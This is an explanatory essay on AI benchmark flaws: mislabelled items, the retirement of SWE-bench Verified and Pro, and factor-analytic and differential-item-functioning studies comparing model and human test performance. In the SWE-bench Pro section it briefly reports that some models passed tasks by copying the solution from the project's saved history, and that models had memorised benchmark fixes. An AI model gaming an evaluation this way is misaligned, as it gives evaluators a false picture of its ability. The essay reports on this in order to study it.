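On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, models made an average of 18.8 errors before the cleaning and 4.3 after, so 77% of their apparent errors came from flaws in the benchmark. The share was 48% on GSM8K and 10% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun test.

Some of the last few percent of errors on such benchmarks were real model failures, though researchers had tended to blame them on bad questions. In one problem, a school needed six-seat buses for 4,422 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. It made this mistake in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Models from that period are long out of date, but the example shows that faulty questions can hide real failures as well as create false ones.

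Checking thousands of items by hand is slow, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use statistics to pick out suspicious ones. Reporting a single average score assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. If it does, a model of ability θ should answer an item of difficulty z correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z))

Models that answer a benchmark item correctly should tend to have higher total scores than models that get it wrong. One audit method flags items where this pattern is reversed. The answer key for such an item may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the grading program may be rejecting correct answers. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. The method can also flag a sound item that requires a different ability from the rest, so someone still has to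 read each flagged question.

Truong and colleagues also report that correcting GSM8K moved the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest in the ranking. When most models score around 95%, a few flawed questions can change the order this much.

Newer and harder benchmarks are not necessarily cleaner. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 668 of them usable as written, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. One question was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to give the acceptance rate if both models were the same. The answer in the original key was below 100%, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the rate is exactly 100%.

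The corrections raised recent models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33% to 43% overall and from 14% to 52% on the changed items. Part of the gain may be artificial, because the team, which works for the model developer Alibaba, used models' answers as evidence when checking and repairing items. Every model scored higher after the corrections, but their ranking stayed the same.

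### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well models write software. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its items from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) and must change the code to resolve it. The grading tests, which are hidden from the model, come from the original repair. Some fail before the repair and should pass after it, while others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

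Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, and some require details that the issue never mentions. In one item, the code must produce a warning worded exactly as in the original repair, although the issue contains no request for one.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to fix this. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 items, and three people checked each one. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of items in which any of the three saw a serious flaw, and released 500 of the rest in August 2024. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones. OpenAI already warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the material in training,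 because the projects are public.

By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 items that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the items, the tests required particular implementation details. One test fails any solution without a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests required work that the issue did not describe. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others.

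The 59.4% figure applies only to the items that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated earlier. If no model could pass those 82 items, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the slowdown in scores just above 80% would be weak evidence about the models.

Some models passed items that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks, and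 Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. These results show that the models had been trained on some of the items, but measuring how many points this added to their scores requires controlled experiments.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development, stopped reporting scores and urged other developers to do the same. The audit supports the decision to stop reporting scores better than it supports the conclusion about gains. Because overly strict tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, the benchmark had become poor evidence of whether models were getting better at programming. They may well have improved over the same period.

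OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 of these as broken, while human engineers classed 249 as broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

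If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete work. The Decoder also reports that some models copied the solution from the project's saved history.

OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, but this time it named no successor. In June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. The switch raised the score of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Epoch AI still documents SWE-bench Verified, but labels it "Flawed".

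Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders cannot recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard, including companies' private benchmarks, come with a record of what reviewers checked and removed, what its makers did to limit leaks, and how models score on any cleaner subset. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or vetting.

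## How scores on different benchmarks go together

Removing the broken tasks from SWE-bench Pro would make its scores more accurate, but they still wouldn't show whether a model is good at programming in particular or at benchmarks in general. Telling these apart requires the model's scores on other benchmarks, so researchers compare many models on many benchmarks and look at which scores rise and fall together. Almost all of them do, and a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest, more consistently than people do across mental tests. Researchers disagree about why the scores are so closely related.

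### From a table of scores to factors

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the average model. Factor analysis with a single factor then assumes that

score = loading × factor + error

This is the equation for questionnaire items with benchmarks in place of items. It has no constant because every column now has a mean of 0. A model has the same level of the factor in every column, while each benchmark has its own loading. The error covers everything specific to the benchmark, such as chance, faulty items and skills that no other benchmark in the table requires.

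Nobody can observe the factor, but the equation has consequences that researchers can check. If the errors are unrelated, two benchmarks correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore have these correlations:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

In practice, researchers calculate the loadings from the correlations. Here the first loading is √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9. Three benchmarks are too few to test whether one factor explains the correlations, because some set of three loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. If one factor is enough, a fourth benchmark with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the others. If it instead correlated at 0.75 with the third, those two would share something that the others lack, and the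 analysis would need a second factor.

The factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance (the squares of the three loadings), or about 65% on average. Some studies report this share of the total variance. Others report a factor's share of the common variance, the part that all the factors together explain. The two percentages are not comparable, because with a single factor the second is always 100%.

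Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep, usually by looking at eigenvalues. An eigenvalue measures how much variance lies along one direction in the table, where 1 equals the variance of a single benchmark. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than a same-sized table of random numbers would normally produce.

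In exploratory factor analysis, software works out which benchmarks belong to which factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify the grouping in advance and check how well the resulting model reproduces the observed correlations. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least about 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be below 0.06 by strict standards and below 0.10 by lenient ones.

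Even a good fit does not show that the factor is an ability. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so in a table that mixes old and new models any two benchmarks will correlate. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with release date at 0.71. The partial correlation, which estimates how closely they would agree among models of the same age, is

(0.80 − 0.71 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.71²) ≈ 0.296 / 0.496 ≈ 0.60

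Even if the benchmarks shared only this link to the date, they would correlate at about 0.50. Psychologists face the same problem when they test children of different ages. Ten-year-olds do better than five-year-olds at both vocabulary and puzzles, so the two tests correlate more strongly across ages than within a single school year.

### How many factors researchers find

In people, scores on different mental tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a stronger pattern in language models. They took the public scores of 3,862 models, removed near-copies to leave 591, and compared these on 12 tests, nine of them built from parts of MMLU. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor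 accounted for 65.6% of the total variance.

Scores correlate more strongly across language models than across people partly because of the tests used. People get tired and take short tests, which makes their scores noisier and lowers correlations. The median test in this set had about 300 items, but the six tests with no more than 52 items still correlated at 0.63. The set also covered a narrow range of abilities, leaving out spatial tasks, for example, and that can raise correlations. But the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human intelligence test, are also narrow, and they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

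Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" because they are not sure it is intelligence. It might instead be achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training. Gignac had argued elsewhere that the evidence may favour achievement, because an intelligence test needs novel problems and models have trained on so much text. Chollet similarly objects to inferring intelligence from skill. Correlations cannot be used to tell which reading is right, and Ilić and Gignac leave the question open.

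Other studies have found more factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks and found three, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together the factors explained 82% of the variance, and they correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. With so few models the fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), but a Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, grouped the tasks similarly.

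The language-modelling factor may partly reflect how its tasks are scored. Three of the four tasks that define it are scored on how efficiently a model predicts text, while most of the other tasks are scored on the model's answers. The social intelligence test that Campbell and Fiske criticised had the same problem.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. They hardly changed when the researchers dropped 30% of the models at random. Some are weak, however. The factor for social and ethical judgment has a highest loading of 0.38, so it explains only about 14% of the variance in the task it fits best.

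Kearns analyzed scores from a much larger sample, 4,395 openly available models, on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about topics such as sarcasm, logic and the order of events. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, but one of them accounted for 72% of the common variance.

All these analyses treat each benchmark or subtask as a unit, although it may mix questions that need different abilities. *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, analyzes individual questions. It extends the item model that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions, which had only one ability, to include several. Each question has a difficulty and a separate value for how much it depends on each ability. Ai2 applied the method to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what any benchmark was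 supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning.

Scores on some safety benchmarks depend more on reasoning than on safety. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, but answering its questions also requires keeping track of who did what. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer, and a model scores better when it fails to provide that knowledge. Models that reason better therefore tend to score worse on it, and a weak model can look safe because it doesn't know the answers.

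| Study | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | How the number of factors was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 0.56 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 0.73 | Revised after the planned model failed | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 0.64 | Parallel analysis | 5, one dominant |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | not given | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
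| Ai2 | 100 | over 34,000 questions | not given | Two dominant dimensions | 2 |

The factor counts conflict less than they seem to. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors in small samples. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, more than a dozen eigenvalues exceed 1, so parallel analysis would probably have kept fewer than eight factors. Maimon and colleagues also required their factors to be uncorrelated. If all the tasks share a general component, this requirement splits it among the factors, so it cannot appear as a general factor. Factor analysis can also only find abilities that the chosen tests bring out, and Ai2's second dimension appeared in a set where 10 of the 16 benchmarks were about safety, a subject missing from most of the other studies.

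More factors do not always make scores more useful. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated with the Arena ranking at 0.73, and a plain average of the task scores at about 0.86. The factors did help predict a new model's scores on all 44 tasks from its results on only 12.

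### Whether the factors match human abilities

A strong general factor could coexist with the broad abilities of CHC theory, which places a general factor above them. Ilić and Gignac tried to confirm this structure by assigning three tests each to fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, with a general factor above all four. The analysis failed because it gave two of the four abilities negative residual variances, and a variance can't be negative. Their final model kept the general factor and merged specialised knowledge with reading and writing, but they had to allow extra links between three pairs of tests to make it fit.

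Their correlations show one reason for the failure. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests. Its correlation with WinoGrande, the pronoun test they had classed as reading, was 0.95. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, HellaSwag does not measure the same ability as the other two reasoning tests. The classification may be wrong, since those two both consist of math word problems.

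Han, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) ran the most direct test of theories of human abilities in *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか？* ("Does the intelligence of LLMs have the same structure as that of humans?"). They tested 88 popular open models on 54 tasks, 48 of them subtasks of the collections AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard. AGIEval consists mostly of questions from human exams, such as university and law school entrance tests. The researchers compared three ways of grouping the tasks. The first used the same four CHC abilities as Ilić and Gignac, and the second used Bloom's taxonomy, an education scheme that runs from remembering and understanding to applying and analysing. For the third, software derived the groups from the scores.

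| Grouping | Tasks | CFI (0.95 or more is good) | RMSEA (0.06 or less is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHC | All | 0.462 | 0.219 |
| Bloom | All | 0.459 | 0.236 |
| Derived from scores | All | 0.757 | 0.150 |
| CHC | AGIEval only | 0.744 | 0.264 |
| CHC | BIG-Bench Hard only | 0.636 | 0.244 |
| Bloom | AGIEval only | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| Derived from scores | Averages for the two collections | 0.984 | 0.112 |

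Neither human theory came close to fitting the full set of tasks. Two of the revised versions reached a good CFI, and Han and colleagues accept them provisionally, but the CHC grouping did not reach an acceptable CFI even after the changes. No version reached a good RMSEA, though a correct model can fail on that index when the sample is smaller than about 200, and their sample was 88. The small sample does not adequately explain a CFI of 0.46.

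The failure does not prove that models lack the CHC abilities. The data-driven grouping also fitted the full set badly, which suggests a problem with the scores themselves. Han and colleagues found many subtasks that every model failed, and such tasks cannot show which abilities go together. The 54 tasks also have 1,431 pairwise correlations, a lot to estimate from 88 models. Someone also had to decide which ability each task needs. In the Bloom grouping, for instance, the only task for "remembering" was counting objects.

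The better results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The data-driven grouping came from the same kind of scores it was then tested on, so it was likely to fit well. Han and colleagues interpret its three factors as specialised knowledge, reasoning and common sense. These resemble some CHC abilities, but labels this broad would resemble abilities in many theories.

Both attempts to confirm CHC theory covered the same four abilities, the ones on which GPT-5 did best in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. Neither included memory, speed, vision or hearing, so most of the scheme's categories have not been tested as descriptions of how models differ. Exploratory results only partly support the scheme. Burnell and colleagues found that tasks they had labelled with the same ability generally correlated most strongly with each other. But in the analysis by Maimon and colleagues, the GSM8K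 word problems load on the factor for specialised knowledge (0.46), as do medical exam questions.

Tests that psychologists designed to isolate one ability may separate abilities better than ordinary benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) confirmed a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models adapted versions of three clinical tests, which measure abstract reasoning, keeping track of locations, and noticing that a rule has changed. Scores on these tests correlated with scores on the standard benchmarks, but Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the tests also measure abilities that those benchmarks don't. Ten models are too few for a factor analysis of the new tests, and a shared factor would not show whether people and models find the same questions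 hard.

### When two tests of the same scores disagree

Most of these studies used models that are now old or small. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard of leading models run by the firm Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. The firm runs all its benchmarks with one harness, so the scores of different companies' models are comparable. Zhu used twelve benchmarks. Four are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks with software tools, and the other eight cover science, knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability at tests. The leaderboard had 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, and 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

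Zhu tested the structure of the scores with a factor analysis, using parallel analysis to choose the number of factors. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the 1.79 that random data could produce, but the second was 0.91, below the random level of 1.57. Under the rule Zhu had set in advance, this meant there was only one factor, so the economic benchmarks could not have a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same factor, but so did a hard coding benchmark and a test of broad knowledge. The three factors correlated with one another at up to 0.72.

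The predictive test had a different result. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, using either a single average or three factor scores. Zhu tested each prediction on models left out of the fitting, and re-estimated the factors each time without those models. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. With each benchmark's variance scaled to 1, the factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). They also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks slightly better, so the information the average misses is not specific to economic tasks.

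The two results can both be right because the tests differ in what they can detect. In the structural test, a second ability counted as a factor only if it explained more variance than one and a half benchmarks contribute. A skill shared by only two or three benchmarks is unlikely to reach that threshold, particularly with 96 models, because random data in a small table also produce large eigenvalues. Such a skill can still improve predictions slightly. For example, if two benchmarks both require a model to use a command line, the score on one helps to predict the score on the other, even among models with the same average. Zhu's predictive test compares both methods on the same models, so it can detect a small but consistent gain.

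The gain appeared with two linear methods but reversed with two methods that use decision trees, where the three factors did worse than the plain average by 0.23 and 0.18, about five or six times the size of the gain. A linear method multiplies each factor score by a weight and adds the results, so it has few numbers to estimate. A decision tree splits the models into groups, such as those above and below some level on one factor, and predicts each group's average score. If a benchmark depends on the sum of several factors, a tree needs many splits to approximate that sum, and with fewer than 80 models to learn from, the groups soon become tiny. The plain average already combines the scores into one number, so a tree only has to split along one scale.

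The reversal is therefore better evidence about decision trees in small samples than about the abilities of models. The tree methods also predicted from the average alone less accurately than the linear methods did. Still, the positive result is less secure because Zhu had not chosen the method in advance.

The gain may not come from several abilities. A plain average weights all eleven benchmarks equally. If they depend on a single ability to different degrees, the best prediction would weight them unequally, and a regression on three factor scores can come closer to those weights than the average can. Three factors could therefore predict better than the average even if there were only one ability. A properly weighted single factor would be the natural comparison, but the one in Zhu's analysis explained only 11% of the variance, apparently because the data barely determine its direction.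 Zhu also left the other economic benchmarks in the table when hiding one of them, so the test cannot show that the economic group as a whole adds anything new.

### What could produce a general factor

The general factor could be an ability that models use for every task, but several separate abilities that improve together would produce the same correlations. Separate abilities might improve together for at least four reasons.

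Larger models tend to do better on everything. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters. It rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. To measure how much of the agreement between subtasks comes from size, Kearns fitted a curve for each subtask that predicted a model's score from its size, then correlated what the curves left unexplained. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for part of the agreement but far from all of it.

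Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. His "structured capabilities" model builds size into the analysis:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder
score = loadings × capabilities + error

Kearns also transformed the scores, because improvement is harder near the top of a percentage scale. On a task with four options, a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 0.29 units on the transformed scale, and a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.77. No single factor dominated in this model. The three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, whereas one factor accounted for 72% in the ordinary analysis. Kearns interprets the three as simple counting and parsing, an intuitive sense of meaning, and multi-step reasoning, which appear in that order as models grow.

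Size does not seem to have broken up the dominant factor, though. Kearns also ran the analysis on transformed scores without size and got almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation must have made the difference. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%, so such percentages depend heavily on the scale of the scores and the details of the analysis. Kearns's model predicted hidden subtasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

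Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. When the analysis included only one configuration for each of 89 models, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. Adjusting for date plausibly lowers the first factor's share, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

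Adjusting for model size or date shows that benchmarks agree more closely in a mixed group of models than they would among models of the same size or date. Neither adjustment shows that the general factor is an illusion, because size and date may raise scores by raising a general ability. Similarly, a ten-year-old has more ability than a five-year-old, and a researcher who removes the effect of age also removes that real difference.

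Models also resemble one another because many open models are modified copies of a few others, and most have learned from much the same text. If related models share strengths and weaknesses, a table of thousands of models contains far less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kearns's 4,395 models have only 64 different architectures. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies partly by comparing models' names, which would miss a copy with an unrelated name. Scores would also rise together if the training data contained the answers to many benchmarks. In related work on the prices of AI services, Zhu found that leaving out benchmarks with signs of such contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (the rankings correlated at 0.998). This suggests that contamination is not the main reason some models rank above others, at least on that leaderboard.

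Scores may also rise together because developers prepare for the same well-known tests. A company with enough money can collect training examples for mathematics, coding and science at once, raising its scores in all three even if each kind of training improves only one skill. None of these studies can distinguish this effect from a general ability, because nearly all their benchmarks were public and popular. The clinical tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted are less obvious targets for developers, but scores on them still correlate with scores on standard benchmarks. This is some evidence that preparation isn't the whole explanation.

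A single ability cannot fully explain the scores either. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models given extra training to follow instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). Ai2's separate safety dimension also shows that models can differ in ways that a general score does not capture. The evidence fits a mixture of broad improvement and more specific skills, and that mixture may change as models and benchmarks change.

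To find out how much of the general factor reflects ability, researchers would need unrelated models of similar size and age, and new tests that no developer had prepared for. Until someone does that study, a general index is most useful for comparing models that are far apart. If a 2026 model scores well above one from 2024 on the index, the newer model is probably better at most things. For choosing between two models released in the same month, Zhu recommends comparing only models from that period and looking at the separate benchmarks as well as the index.

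## Comparing humans and models question by question

Equal scores can hide different abilities. Suppose a student and a chatbot each get 14 out of 20 on a chemistry test with ten calculations and ten questions about diagrams. The student gets seven of each kind right, while the chatbot gets all ten calculations right but only four of the diagram questions. On a second test of 20 diagram questions, the student would probably get about 14 again and the chatbot only about eight. Factor analyses of whole benchmarks use total scores like these, so they can miss such a difference. Researchers have to compare the answers to individual questions to find it.

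### Matching people and models with the same score

Raw percentages on each question can mislead when one group is better overall. If chatbots are better at chemistry than humans, they should score higher on most questions, so a question on which the two groups score the same may be unusually hard for chatbots. Psychologists account for this by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), which compares people from different groups who have the same overall score. The same method works with chatbots as the second group.

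The matching score is usually a test-taker's total on all the other questions, so that the question under study does not affect its own comparison. In the simplest method, named after the statisticians Mantel and Haenszel, researchers sort everyone into bands by this score and compare the groups within each band. Suppose one band contains 100 people and 100 chatbot answer sheets, with these results on a particular question:

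| | Right | Wrong | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 20 | 80/20 = 4 |
| Chatbots | 40 | 60 | 40/60 ≈ 0.67 |

The odds ratio is (80 × 60)/(20 × 40) = 6. A ratio of 1 would mean that people and chatbots with the same score have the same chance of success. Under ETS guidelines, a ratio below 1.5 is negligible, 1.5 to 2 is moderate, and 2 or more is large, so a ratio of 6 is a large disadvantage for chatbots. When chatbots have the advantage, the limits are 1/1.5 and 1/2.

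With several bands, the method combines them into one ratio:

α = Σ(aₖdₖ/nₖ) / Σ(bₖcₖ/nₖ)

In band k, aₖ people are right and bₖ wrong, cₖ chatbots are right and dₖ wrong, and nₖ is the total. The single band above gives 24/4, which is again 6. But a combined ratio can hide a gap that changes with ability. If chatbots lead among low scorers and trail among high scorers, the two effects may cancel out. Logistic regression can detect this:

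ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

P is the chance of a correct answer, R is the score on the other questions, and G is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If β₃ is zero, the gap is the same at every score and β₂ gives its size. In the example, β₂ would be ln(1/6), or about −1.79. If β₃ is not zero, the gap grows, shrinks or reverses as scores rise.

Both methods assume that the matching score means the same thing in both groups. In the opening example, the student and the chatbot both score 14, and a DIF analysis would show that the diagram questions are unusually hard for the chatbot and the calculations unusually easy. It could not show which kind of question better reflects knowledge of chemistry, because each kind looks unusual only in comparison with the other.

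### Chatbots on a chemistry test and an entrance exam

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski et al., 2026) applied both methods to two multiple-choice tests. One was a 22-question high-school chemistry test taken by 931 students, and the other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with answers from more than 4,800 people. The team uploaded each test as a PDF to six chatbots, an older and a newer one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked for a list of final answers. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, which gave 120 answer sheets per test.

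In chemistry, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%. These averages are similar, but scores on individual questions often differed widely. The chatbots did better on 14 questions and the students on eight. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 exam questions. Logistic regression, for which the team also required a minimum improvement in fit, flagged ten on each test.

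To find out how many of these flags could be false alarms, the team replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Since the two groups then differed only by chance, any flag was a mistake. Mantel–Haenszel produced scattered false alarms on both tests, at rates of up to 10% for some questions. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged questions 5, 9 and 10, which more than 90% of students get right and which hardly distinguish strong students from weak ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend logistic regression, and only for questions whose results correlate at least 0.20 with the score on the rest of the test.

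Mantel–Haenszel also flagged all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, but the two published lists disagree on every one about which group had the advantage. For chemistry, the percentages show that the logistic regression list is right. The eight questions that the Mantel–Haenszel list labels as easier for chatbots are exactly the eight on which students did better. Matching can reverse a small gap, but it is very unlikely to reverse all eight when the groups' averages are only five points apart. Swapped labels are a much simpler explanation than the one Zeinfeld and colleagues give, which is that matching reveals reversals that raw averages miss. The team gave the logistic regression labels to two chemistry experts, who tried to explain the differences.

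| Question | Students right | Chatbots right | What the question requires, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Tracking amount, volume and concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to the whole experiment, not just the metal |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Assigning oxidation states by rule |
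| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting simplified diagrams and labels for particles in solution |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | The same |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Careful reading and a calculation from gas volume to mass |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Seeing that "the same conditions" makes gas volumes proportional to amounts |

The experts conclude that chatbots do well where formal rules apply and avoid misconceptions that mislead students, while students do better with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. Parts of this explanation are convincing. For instance, the chatbots did badly on both diagram questions, though the chat services may also have had trouble reading images in a PDF. The point about long calculations is weaker, because question 16 also has several steps and the chatbots did very well on it. The experts also knew which group each question favoured before they looked for reasons, and they did not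 examine unflagged questions, some of which may have the same features.

A larger problem is that the 20 runs of each chatbot are not independent. If a chatbot misreads a diagram, it will probably misread it again, so later runs add little information. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of such a sample as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of answer sheets, m is the number per chatbot and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between chatbots. If ρ were 0.5, the 120 answer sheets would carry about as much information as 11 independent examinees. The placebo checks could not reveal this, because each placebo group consisted of 60 different people. The results are reasonable evidence about these six chatbots on these questions, but six is a very small sample of chatbots in general.

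The six chatbots also fall into two groups, with the newer ones scoring much higher than the older ones. An average of 50% on a question may therefore mean that one group passes and the other fails. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that the newer models may have seen the questions in training, which would look like a chatbot advantage.

### Whether the same questions are hard for both

On the chemistry test, a question's difficulty for students barely predicts its difficulty for chatbots. The two groups' success rates on the 22 questions have a correlation of −0.07. With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.4, so moderate agreement is possible but strong agreement is unlikely.

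Other evidence shows more agreement. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments with simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which people and models both did worse as the tasks became harder. It also cites research in which models succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer.

These results are compatible because they cover different ranges of difficulty. Almost any test-taker finds adding two ten-digit numbers harder than adding 3 and 4. The questions on a school chemistry test are all meant for the same students, and one may be harder than another because it invites a misconception or uses an unfamiliar diagram, which need not affect models as it affects people. Human difficulty is therefore a fair guide to whether a model will struggle with much harder work of the same kind, but a poor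 guide to which of two similar exam questions it will get wrong. A company that lets a model answer customers based on an exam score needs to know about both kinds of failure.

### Comparing factors on the same questionnaire

DIF concerns single questions, but a whole test can also have a different structure in two groups. Psychologists who test for measurement invariance therefore first check whether the items form the same factors in both groups, and only then compare the loadings and constants.

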